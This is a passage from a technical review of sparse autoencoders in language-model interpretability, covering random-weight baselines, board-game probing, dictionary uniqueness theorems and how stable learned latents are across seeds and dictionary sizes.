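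A fairer test for such latents would use contrast passages that contain the same token in other contexts. A latent for "the" in mathematics should keep its score on this test, but the description "fires on *the*" would no longer distinguish the passages that activate the latent from the contrast passages.

### A narrower claim in the revised paper

In the first version of the paper, Heap and colleagues wrote that SAEs do not always distinguish trained from randomized models, which suggests that SAEs "provide limited insights into the computational structure learned by the underlying model". When they revised the paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they changed the subject of the title from SAEs to the scores, calling it *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

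The new abstract is also more cautious. It reports similar scores "in many settings" and concludes that high average scores "do not, by themselves, guarantee that learned, computationally relevant features have been recovered". Heap and colleagues now call the common measures "useful but insufficient proxies". They recommend that researchers routinely include random-weight baselines and develop measures of abstractness.

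The evidence better supports the narrower claim. An SAE can only describe the activations it receives, and a random-weight network does have activations with sparse structure tied to tokens. An SAE that finds this structure is working correctly, but the resulting score does not measure what the network learned. Even the first version of the paper did not say that trained and random-weight networks had the same latents, and it described entropy as "not a direct measure" of abstractness. It also left open why random-weight networks have readable latents.

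### Chess and Othello

Auto-interpretability tests whether the latents an SAE finds can be described. A researcher can also start from a list of properties that a trained network should represent and look for latents that match them. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) did this with board games in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, and in their tests the trained and random-weight networks gave different results.

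The experiments used two small transformers of the same design, with eight layers and activations of 512 dimensions. One had been trained to predict moves in 16 million human chess games, the other in 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. The transcripts list only the moves, so a network has to compute the positions of the pieces from all the moves so far. Earlier studies had shown that both trained networks do this by using simple classifiers to read the board from their activations.

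The listed properties were statements such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 12 types of piece and 64 squares, which gives 768 statements. Othello has two colours and 64 squares, which gives 128. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations from the sixth layer and measured two things.

Coverage asks whether any single latent matches a given property. It relies on the F1 score, which combines precision P (how often the property holds when the latent fires) and recall R (how often the latent fires when the property holds):

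F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Coverage takes the F1 score of the best latent for each property and averages these scores over all properties. Board reconstruction combines latents. It first uses 1,000 games to find all latents that indicate some property with a precision of at least 0.95. In 1,000 new games, it counts a property as present whenever at least one of its latents fires, then compares the predicted board with the real one.

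| Game and measure | SAE, random-weight network | SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The figures are the best each technique achieved. In chess, reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.01, so the random-weight network had almost no latents that reliably indicated a piece on a square. Its coverage was higher than zero, but even a latent that carries no information can contribute to coverage. A latent that fires on every position has perfect recall, and if the property holds in 15% of positions, its F1 score is 0.26.

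Coverage is much lower than reconstruction in the trained networks because a latent can be precise without being complete. For example, a latent that fires only when the knight on f3 is part of a common opening position might have a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.5. Its F1 score would be only 0.66, but other latents may cover the remaining cases. The linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled boards, scores higher on both coverage and reconstruction, so the SAEs miss some of the board information in the activations.

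### Why language may differ

The board-game experiment differs from the one on Pythia in two ways. First, no single token gives the board position. The last move shows where one piece went, but the position depends on the whole game, and a random-weight network has not been trained to compute it. In English, by contrast, individual words carry much of their meaning, so even in a random-weight network, a latent that only detects "vegetables" looks like a concept.

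Second, the measures differ. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues decided in advance which properties counted, so a latent that only detected a token didn't add to the score unless that token revealed the board. Many of the latents that the SAEs found in the trained game networks reflected surface properties of the transcript, such as the presence of certain tokens. If the researchers had asked a language model to describe whatever the latents fired on, the random-weight networks might have scored well here too.

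The second difference probably matters a lot, because language models must also track properties that can't be read from any single token, such as who is speaking or what an argument is about. But nobody has a complete list of these properties, and it is hard to apply the board-game method to ordinary text without one.

A partial substitute is to test for a few concepts that people have labelled. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of eight evaluations for SAEs, compared the trained Pythia-1B with its step-0 version at layer 10. As in the Heap study, the auto-interpretability score was only slightly higher for the trained model. Three tests based on labelled concepts showed clearer differences, though not all in the same direction.

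Sparse probing checks whether one latent, or a handful, is enough to detect a labelled concept such as positive sentiment. The trained model did clearly better than the random one on this test and on spurious correlation removal, which starts with a classifier that should recognise people's professions but has also picked up on gender. Researchers set a small number of gender-related latents, typically 20, to zero and check whether the classifier's accuracy on professions improves. A good result requires the information about gender to be concentrated in a few latents.

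The random-weight model scored higher on targeted probe perturbation, in which researchers remove the latents most relevant to one class of text and check whether only that class's classifier gets worse. One possible reason is that different classes use different words, so a network that merely keeps words apart would also keep the classes apart. Karvonen and colleagues point out another oddity in the test, which favours SAEs with more than 400 active latents, far above the usual range.

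This result comes from one layer of one model, but as with the board games, networks with random weights fall furthest behind trained ones when the test requires information that the token alone does not provide. A comparison of two trained models in *SAEBench* points the same way. Reconstruction followed similar trends in Pythia-160M and in Gemma-2-2B, a larger and more capable model, but the results on labelled concepts differed substantially. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model having learned the concepts less well. A test of what training adds needs this sensitivity to what a network has learned.

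### Which training claim survives

In the Pythia experiments, SAEs trained on three kinds of random-weight network had auto-interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the trained networks, and broadly similar reconstruction, across a hundredfold range of model sizes. For these models, this refutes one form of the training claim, that a dictionary's readability, as the usual scores measure it, is a product of training. A high average score and high explained variance are therefore not evidence, on their own, that the network learned the structure an SAE finds. Better scores than neurons or random directions do not help, because those baselines come from the same trained network.

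A weaker claim still holds: training adds latents of a kind that random-weight networks lack. The best evidence is from chess and Othello, where researchers chose the properties beforehand and found a huge difference between trained and random-weight networks. For language, the evidence is that entropy rises with depth and that some latents fire on many tokens yet still have accurate descriptions. Results from the shuffled one-layer model are consistent with both findings. The multilingual latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet also supports the claim.

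It is less clear how much of a typical dictionary falls into this category. Measured by entropy, a latent for a word in a particular context is simple, although it may depend on training. Entropy also doesn't distinguish a broad concept from a mixture. The share seems to depend on the layer, too. In the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, many of the trained model's latents are about as token-bound as those of its randomized versions, and the gap appears only in later layers.

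It is still odd that random-weight networks have sparse, readable structure at all. Heap and colleagues suggest that either the structure is already in the text and random layers preserve it, or random layers create some of it.

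## Why random networks give readable features

If random layers only preserve structure, an SAE trained on their outputs should find whatever was already sparse in the text, mainly the identity of each token. If random layers create structure, the SAE should find sparse directions even when the input has none. Much of a network is linear, and a line of algebra shows that the linear parts preserve structure.

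### A linear map keeps the sources

Suppose an activation has the form

x = Dz + ε,

where z lists the strengths of some sources, few of them different from zero. The columns of D are the sources' directions, and ε is a little noise with covariance Σ. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The result is again a sparse sum plus noise, with the same z. The directions are now the columns of WD, and the noise has covariance WΣWᵀ. This derivation, which Heap and colleagues use, does not require W to be trained.

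Take three sources in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and let W have the rows (1, 2) and (−1, 1). W maps these directions to (1, −1), (2, 1) and (−3, 0). If only the third source is active, with strength 2, then x = (−2, −2) and Wx = (−6, 0), which is twice the new third direction. If the first two sources are active with strength 1 each, then x = (1, 1) and Wx = (3, 0), the sum of the first two new directions. When only one source is active at a time, a scatter plot of x has three arms, and a scatter plot of Wx has three arms in different directions. An SAE trained on Wx would learn different decoder directions from one trained on x, but its latents could fire on exactly the same data points.

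Auto-interpretability scores depend on where a latent fires, so they depend on z. A random W can change every direction without changing the scores.

The map does have to keep the sources distinct. If it added the two coordinates, it would send the first two sources to the same number, and no SAE could separate them. A map that keeps the sources distinct can still make them harder for an SAE to separate. In the example, the first two directions start out perpendicular and end up about 72 degrees apart, so each interferes with the other.

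Large random matrices usually keep different sparse combinations of sources distinguishable. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, cite the standard result that if at most k of m sources are active, a random map to n dimensions almost certainly does this as long as n is at least Ck log(m/k), where C is a constant. The number of dimensions can therefore be far smaller than the number of sources.

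Isely, Hillar and Sommer (2010), in *Deciphering subsampled data*, tested this on images. They built patches of 256 pixels by adding eight components from a fixed set, and used a random matrix to compress each patch to 128 numbers. A dictionary-learning algorithm received only the compressed numbers. When the components were cosine patterns, 95.4% of the learned codes had exactly the right eight components active, and all of them did once the researchers discarded very small values.

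Patches from natural photographs are only approximately sparse, but the method worked on them too. Hillar and Sommer point out that the dictionary learned from compressed photographs looked like noise. But when they correlated each unit's activity with the original images, the familiar edge-like patterns of sparse coding reappeared. Similarly, a person can't interpret a latent in a random-weight network by looking at its direction, but can by reading the passages where it fires.

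### Tokens as sparse sources

Text is sparse in a simple sense. We can write each token as a vector with one entry for each vocabulary item, 1 for the token itself and 0 for all others, so exactly one source is active. The embedding layer multiplies this vector by a matrix, so it is a linear map of the kind just described, with the matrix's columns serving as D.

The matrix D can be random, provided it stays fixed. This fits the Pythia results, where redrawing the embeddings barely changed the scores, but giving a token a new vector at every occurrence, which leaves no fixed D to find, reduced them to chance. The dictionary was also large enough, even for the largest model. Activations in Pythia-6.9B have 4,096 dimensions, so an SAE with 64 times as many latents has about 262,000, or about five for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

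### Sparse data in a random MLP

The algebraic argument doesn't extend to the nonlinear functions in a network, because the ReLU of a sum is generally not the sum of the ReLUs, so Heap and colleagues used simulations. In the simplest, they drew 10,000 samples of three sources from a Lomax distribution, projected them to two dimensions with a random matrix, and passed the result through an untrained two-layer MLP with eight hidden neurons. The Lomax distribution has a heavy tail: with the settings they chose, half the values are below 1 but one in a hundred is above 99. Occasionally, then, one source is much larger than the others, and the data point lies far out along an arm.

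The output still had arms, with fewer points between them than in the input. This is partly because doubling the input to a ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output, so the network turns a straight arm into another straight arm whatever its weights are. It distorts mixtures of sources, because no such rule holds for them.

One two-dimensional picture is weak evidence, and Heap and colleagues followed it with a larger test. They generated data using a method that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published in 2022, which places 512 source directions at random in 256 dimensions and activates about five per data point. The sources are correlated, and some are much rarer than others. As a control, they used Gaussian (normally distributed) data with the same mean and standard deviation but no sparse sources. They passed both datasets through an untrained MLP with 1,024 hidden neurons and trained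 separate SAEs on the inputs and the outputs.

On the inputs, the SAEs recovered the true directions almost perfectly when the L1 penalty was in the right range. The outputs of a nonlinear network have no known true directions to compare with, so Heap and colleagues varied the L1 penalty and plotted explained variance against sparsity. The curve is better when the data have a sparse description, because an SAE can then reach high explained variance while its latents stay sparse.

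Before the MLP, the sparse data had a much better curve than the Gaussian data. After it, the sparse data was only slightly ahead at a given explained variance. Heap and colleagues took this to suggest that a random MLP's outputs are fairly sparse whatever the input, which counts in favour of creation.

Heap and colleagues repeated the test on GloVe vectors, which represent words by how often they occur near other words. The GloVe vectors had a smaller lead over their Gaussian control than the artificial data had. Passing them through a random MLP improved the curves of both the word vectors and the control. This is some further evidence that random layers add sparsity, though it comes from a single random seed, compared with ten for the artificial data. They say they also ran the test on Pythia's embedding matrices, but they plot curves only for GloVe, so the published results don't show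 how sparse the embeddings in their main experiment were.

These curves measure whether a sparse description exists, not whether a person could interpret it or whether it involves the same z as before. Gaussian data have no sources, so when a random MLP makes them look sparse, the new directions can only come from the MLP's weights. There is no reason for those directions to match words or topics.

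The unreadable latents from the noise control in the Pythia experiment suggest the same conclusion, but that control kept the trained weights, so it does not cleanly test what random layers do to noise. A better test would feed fresh noise into a network with random weights.

Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation dominates. Creation could help explain why SAEs reconstruct the activations of random-weight networks so well, but it is a poor explanation of why the latents are readable. Preservation looks much more likely to explain that.

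### Skip connections and untrained attention

The toy MLPs replace their input, whereas a transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, which a skip connection carries around the layer. The residual stream at every depth is therefore a sum that still includes the current token's embedding.

*Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) found that in a network made only of attention layers, the vectors of different tokens converge at a doubly exponential rate as depth increases, and that skip connections counteract this collapse. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) found that the skip connections must be strong enough compared with the layers' outputs, or tokens in an untrained network still grow more alike with depth.

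What untrained attention adds to the residual stream depends on the size of its parameters. Attention gives each token a weighted average of vectors from the context, with weights based on scores between pairs of tokens. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, analyzed random scores in the limit of very long sequences and found a sharp threshold in the spread of the scores. The weights are nearly equal below this threshold, while above it attention concentrates on a few arbitrary tokens. For a sequence of 1,024 nearly perpendicular token vectors, their formula puts the threshold at a standard deviation of about 3.7.

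Common starting weights are far below that. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) describes a scheme in which most weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. For normalized activations of 1,024 dimensions, this gives the attention scores a standard deviation of about 0.4, so attention at the start of training should be close to a plain average.

With equal weights, one attention layer turns the vector xₜ of token t into

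xₜ + Vx̄ = Dzₜ + VDz̄,

where V is a random matrix, x̄ is the average vector of the context, and z̄ lists how frequent each token is in that context. The first term depends only on the current token and should yield single-token latents. The second depends on the vocabulary of the passage. Program code and LaTeX have distinctive vocabularies, so this term might yield latents that fire across a broad kind of text. It should usually be the weaker of the two, because averaging cancels: the mean of 100 perpendicular vectors of equal length is only a tenth as long as each of them.

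This step from architecture to latents is an inference, since none of the studies of untrained attention trained an SAE. It fits the shuffled one-layer model, whose latents fired either on one token or on seemingly arbitrary parts of code and LaTeX. The inference is safest for networks at their actual starting weights, because weights randomly redrawn at their trained scale may be large enough to push attention over the threshold.

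Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) partly tested this in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. They trained a series of SAEs on checkpoints of Pythia-410M, starting with the untrained network. Latents for single tokens, such as "century", were there from the first checkpoint. Most of the others looked like noise at first, and latents for concepts such as user authentication formed gradually.

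To measure this, Xu and colleagues took the 25 token occurrences that most strongly activate a latent at the end of training. At each earlier checkpoint, they then calculated how similar the network's activations on those occurrences were to one another, compared with those on random occurrences. For single-token latents the similarity was high from the start, as expected if 25 occurrences of "century" all carry the same embedding through the skip connections. For concept latents it generally started lower and rose. The results support the inference about token latents but show no sign of broad-context latents.

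### Preserving and computing

Heap and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may be interpreting random-weight networks faithfully. Random layers can even be useful. Zhong and Andreas froze the inner layers of transformers at random values, trained only the embedding and output layers, and obtained networks that could perform some algorithmic tasks. But a latent that fires on "record" isn't evidence that random layers are doing useful work, because the token alone predicts when it fires. The SAE has in effect reversed the embedding, and the layers in between only left it recoverable.

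An SAE also doesn't find everything that the activations determine. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that a transformer with standard random weights gives every prompt a different activation at its last token, with probability one. So in principle, an untrained network's activation after a chess transcript determines the whole board. But SAEs recovered almost none of the board from the random-weight chess network. The tokens were available as a sparse linear sum, but the positions of the pieces were available in that form only after training.

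Single-token latents therefore don't support the claim about training, because a fixed vector for each token and a skip connection are enough to produce them. A stricter null model than a random-weight network would leave out the layers and train an SAE on the current token's embedding plus the average embedding of its context. Any latent that closely matches one from that SAE could be explained without training or computation.

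The same latent may still mean something different in a trained network, which does not preserve token identity by default. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) cites Zhang and Bowman's finding that untrained LSTMs, an older kind of language network, preserved the identity of the word they had just processed better than trained ones. The paper attributes the difference to the training objective, which makes a network discard information about the current word as it moves towards a prediction. A token latent deep in a trained network may therefore be there because training preserved that information.

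Training may also build on what the random weights already provide. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and matched latents by where they fired. In each model they identified about 50 latents whose firing patterns stayed stable through most of training, and about a third of these were already weakly active before the first update. By step 1,000, under 1% of the way through training, the firing patterns were close to their final form while the decoder directions were still near random, as we would expect if z were stable while D changed. These latents are a small, selected group, and weak activity is an easy criterion to meet, but for these latents training seems to have strengthened a pattern that was partly there at the start.

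## Whether there is only one dictionary to find

The argument that random layers preserve sparse sources assumes that each activation x equals Dz, with one correct set of directions D and one correct list of strengths z. But an SAE receives only x. If another dictionary reproduces the same activations just as sparsely, the SAE's loss doesn't favour the correct one. The uniqueness claim therefore depends on whether the activations determine D and z, and on whether training finds them if they do. Barez and colleagues list these as separate problems for SAEs, identifiability and instability across seeds, where a seed is the number that fixes an SAE's random starting values.

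### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose someone already knows the dictionary and wants only the strengths. If two codes z and z′, each with at most k non-zero entries, give the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. So the code is unique as long as no combination of up to 2k directions cancels out. Theorems often assume a slightly stronger condition, the lower restricted isometry property:

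‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k non-zero entries,

where γ is a positive constant. This rules out small groups of directions that are too similar, and it is easier to satisfy when few directions are active at once. The three directions at 120 degrees in the earlier SAE example satisfy it for k = 1, because no two of them cancel, but not for k = 2, because all three add up to zero.

When the dictionary is unknown too, the data must also contain the features in varied combinations. If they do, only one dictionary with the given number of directions and active entries fits the data, apart from the order of its directions. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) credit this result to Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), Hillar and Sommer, and Garfinkle and Hillar (2019).

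Features that always occur together violate the requirement. Suppose a network represents Cyrillic script along f₁ = (1, 0) and the Russian language along f₂ = (0, 1), and that in the data all Cyrillic text is Russian and all Russian text is Cyrillic. The two features are then active on exactly the same texts, though their strengths may vary. The directions g₁ = (2, 1) and g₂ = (1, 2), left longer than one to keep the numbers simple, reproduce the activations exactly:

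| Activation | Strengths on f₁ and f₂ | Strengths on g₁ and g₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1/3 and 1/3 |
| (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |

The wrong directions give a sparser code, with 1.33 active entries on average instead of 2. They would also give a lower L1 penalty, even if they were scaled to length one. None of this depends on the seed, so many SAEs trained with different seeds could learn the same wrong directions.

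Adding a Bulgarian text, which is in Cyrillic but not in Russian, would determine f₁. Its activation is (1, 0), which the true dictionary can represent with one active entry. The directions g₁ and g₂ would need strengths of 2/3 and −1/3, but latents cannot be negative, so they cannot represent this text. A Russian text in Latin letters would determine f₂ in the same way.

Because the problem is NP-hard, even a unique dictionary may be hard to find. Efficient algorithms with guarantees, such as one that Arora, Ge and Moitra published in 2014, need extra assumptions, for instance that the directions are nearly perpendicular. An SAE's loss also has many local optima, settings that no small change improves, so two training runs can end at different ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as the data grow, an SAE trained on a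 random share of the data ends up with the same directions as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that all the best solutions share the same directions and that training reaches one of them, and more data cannot ensure either condition.

### A theorem about rival dictionaries

The classical results compare dictionaries of the same size, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. Peng and colleagues proved a broader result. They assume an exact form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is a sum of at most K out of M fixed directions, called atoms, with positive strengths and nothing left over. The atoms must satisfy the isometry condition, and every set of K atoms must occur together at varied strengths.

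Take any rival dictionary that satisfies the isometry condition and also reproduces every activation exactly, using at most k of its m directions at a time. Then:

- k cannot be smaller than K.
- If m = M and k = K, the rival is the atomic dictionary in a different order.
- If m is smaller than M, then k is at least 2K.

If the atomic dictionary has 100,000 atoms and at most 50 are active at a time, a dictionary with even one fewer direction would need at least 100 active entries on some input. The theorem does not cover dictionaries with both more directions and more active entries than the atomic dictionary.

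Real SAEs reproduce activations only approximately and may be far too small. For these, Peng and colleagues proved what they call the recovery principle. It concerns dictionaries with fewer than M directions and at most K active, whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Suppose that no atom always accompanies another and that strengths vary freely. Such a dictionary then contains, to any chosen accuracy, every atom i with

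pᵢ ≥ C · T(m).

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and T(m) is the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. The constant C depends on the accuracy but not on m or M. Because T(m) shrinks as m grows, larger SAEs should recover a growing set of the most common atoms.

If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guarantee covers only on the order of √m atoms in a dictionary of m. For a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, that is 64, up to a constant factor.

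Some features are nested, as when every text about dogs is also about animals. For this case, Peng and colleagues proved that a large enough dictionary has latents with the right firing patterns for both, although their directions may differ from the atoms. The reason is an identity:

z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)f₁ + z₂(f₂ − λf₁).

Let f₁ stand for animals and f₂ for dogs. For any positive λ, the right-hand side uses a different direction for dogs, but both strengths are still positive on the same texts. This can fail when λ is negative. With λ = −1, the animal strength becomes z₁ − z₂, which is zero whenever the two strengths are equal. The animal latent then stops firing on dogs, and the code is sparser than the true one. Researchers call this absorption. Peng and colleagues rule it out by assuming that the dog feature is sometimes stronger than the animal feature, which may or may not hold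 in a real network.

Peng and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, so any doubt concerns the assumptions. All the theorems assume the linear representation hypothesis and do not establish it. Peng and colleagues concede that a reader could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis. The theorems also don't require a trained network. For example, in the embedding layer of a transformer with random weights, the unique dictionary is the vocabulary.

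### Same data, different seeds

If SAEs find the one right dictionary, changing the seed should change only the order of the latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with TopK SAEs that received the same activations in the same order. They paired latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, using the Hungarian algorithm, which matches every latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

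For SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of the latents met this standard, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. The share fell with larger dictionaries or more active latents, and rose with longer training. Across nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, an average of about 35% of each SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

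Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on definite articles and similar words in legal language, and its description had a detection score of 0.91. The closest latent in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.27, and its vague description, about punctuation and short connecting words, scored 0.46. Whether an SAE finds a readable latent may therefore depend on the seed. In general, though, the latents shared by all nine SAEs fired most often and those unique to one SAE fired least often, as the recovery principle would predict.

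Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the exercise with 96 seeds, using TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions, and counted a latent as reappearing in another run if any direction in that run's SAE had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

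The type of SAE made a large difference to stability. TopK SAEs with 64 active latents had 52% stable and 10% unstable latents, with an explained variance of 0.89. ReLU SAEs of similar sparsity had 81% stable and only 0.3% unstable latents, but a lower explained variance of 0.83. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK. But as the Cyrillic example shows, an L1 penalty can favour the same wrong directions every time, so the higher agreement doesn't show that ReLU latents are closer to the right directions.

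More training reduced the share of unstable latents in the GPT-2 experiment, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The unstable latents also mattered less individually. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random groups of stable or unstable latents from the reconstruction, making the unstable groups four times as large because unstable latents fire less often. Deleting the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the network's predictions.

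The unstable latents differed from run to run but lay in much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents and found that these accounted for other runs' unstable latents almost as well. Their explanation is that SAEs find a region reliably but divide it up differently. They demonstrated this on artificial data in which 20 of 100 features shared a single plane. Any three directions in a plane can be combined so that they cancel out, so the isometry condition fails when up to eight features are active. SAEs with different seeds found the plane but disagreed about the 20 directions within it. This shows how instability can arise, although the instability of real latents may have other causes.

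### Splitting and merging

If there is only one dictionary to find, SAEs of different sizes should also agree, at least in the sense that a larger one adds to what a smaller one found. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), using eight ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 with 768 to 98,304 latents each. They moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the change in reconstruction error.

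Adding latents that resembled nothing in the smaller SAE, such as one that fired on the phrase "make sure", mostly reduced the error, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. Adding latents that did resemble existing ones, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, tended to increase the error because the stitched SAE then included the same information twice. Replacing the existing latents with these similar ones worked better than adding them.

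Some of these swaps replaced one latent with several narrower ones, like the base64 latents of Bricken and colleagues. Researchers call this splitting. But some latents in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests merging. Leask and colleagues illustrate the incentive to merge with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

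This example is consistent with the theorem about rivals because it lacks the variety the theorem requires. No input is both red and blue, and the strengths of colour and shape do not vary independently. If blue = (1, 0) and square = (0, 1), a single direction along (1, 1) can reproduce an equal mixture but not (2, 1), where blue is twice as strong as square. Whether merging helps therefore depends on how independently the strengths vary in a real network, which nobody has established.

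Leask and colleagues looked for merged latents by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 "meta-latents", and it broke each of the first SAE's 49,152 latents into about four of them. The parts of a latent for Albert Einstein, for example, included meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's parts and five latents to choose from, it picked the right one 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

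The decompositions explain 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. Still, many of the meta-latents resembled latents in an SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size yields a unique, complete and indivisible set of units, and that researchers should choose the size to suit the task.

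### Latents that persist

Peng and colleagues instead theorize that splitting is a passing effect of dictionaries that are too small or too sparse. They tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, allowing 32 active latents in the smallest and 128 in the largest.

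In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in all five larger SAEs. When Peng and colleagues instead matched latents by where they fired, the figures were 60% and 66%. Latents that fired more often were more likely to persist.

They also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different datasets, for instance one based on Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Depending on the pair, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. The same comparison for principal components gave a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%, so the overlap isn't just a result of the activations varying in similar ways.

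Peng and colleagues studied nested features by tracking latents for words beginning with "a" in SAEs of different sizes. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent fired on nearly all such words. In the SAE with 2,048, the best latent for "a" fired on only 24% of words beginning with "ab", and a separate latent fired on most of them. In the SAE with 131,072, a latent for "a" again fired on 95% of the "ab" words, alongside one for "ab" itself. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest one, so in this case splitting came mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. The SAEs of Leask and colleagues averaged only 35 to 44 active latents at every size, which may have encouraged splitting and merging.

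The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with an SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict standard for a match. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, 2%, 17% and 29% of latents matched. For ReLU SAEs, 28%, 41% and 47% did. But the reconstructions from SAEs trained on only 5 million activations preserved the network's predictions almost as well as those from the SAE trained on 500 million. Good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that an SAE has found particular directions.

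These comparisons may overstate the agreement. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, both latents have the same index number, which is very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random values. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs that all used the same seed.

Ghosh and colleagues also varied which activations they trained on. Picking activations that lay far apart usually gave better auto-interpretability scores than random sampling but worse reconstruction, so which training set is best depends on the measure. The recovery principle also implies that the choice of training set affects the dictionary, because the principle ranks atoms by how common they are in the data.

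### Why the figures differ

| Study | Difference between the SAEs | Latents | Directions compared | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Seed | 131,072 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | Seed | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Seed | 16,384 | Decoder | 75% |
| Peng and colleagues, embedding models | Size | 4,096, against all larger sizes | Decoder | 69–73% |
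| Peng and colleagues, embedding models | Dataset | 16,384 | Decoder | 26–59% |

The percentages refer to dictionaries of very different sizes. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, 70% is about 2,900, while 30% of 131,072 is about 39,000. The persistent latents that Peng and colleagues found could make up only about 2% of their largest dictionary, so their result is compatible with a large dictionary whose rarer latents mostly depend on the seed.

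Size alone has no uniform effect, however. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M.

The matching rule probably matters too. Whether each latent needs its own partner makes little difference, since both seed studies tried the alternative and got nearly the same matches. Only two studies, by Paulo and Belrose and by Ghosh and colleagues, applied the stricter test of requiring the encoder directions to agree. Paulo and Belrose's 42% is for Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents. For the same model and dictionary size, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 57% of latents in a middle layer reappeared in nearly every run, but they also used different text and the residual stream instead of an MLP layer.

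All these studies use a cosine threshold of 0.7, which is far above chance but allows two directions to be 45 degrees apart. In 3,072 dimensions, even the closest of 131,072 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.1 with a given direction. A match shows that two latents are related, but not that they are the same. For example, the "a" latent in the SAE with 2,048 latents points in almost the same direction as the "a" latent in the largest SAE, yet it fails to activate on three quarters of the "ab" words, while the largest SAE's latent nearly always activates on them.

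The kind of network also differs. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, whereas a residual stream has one for each token and also carries information that later layers use. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next test of their theory.

### Persistence and the random-weight test

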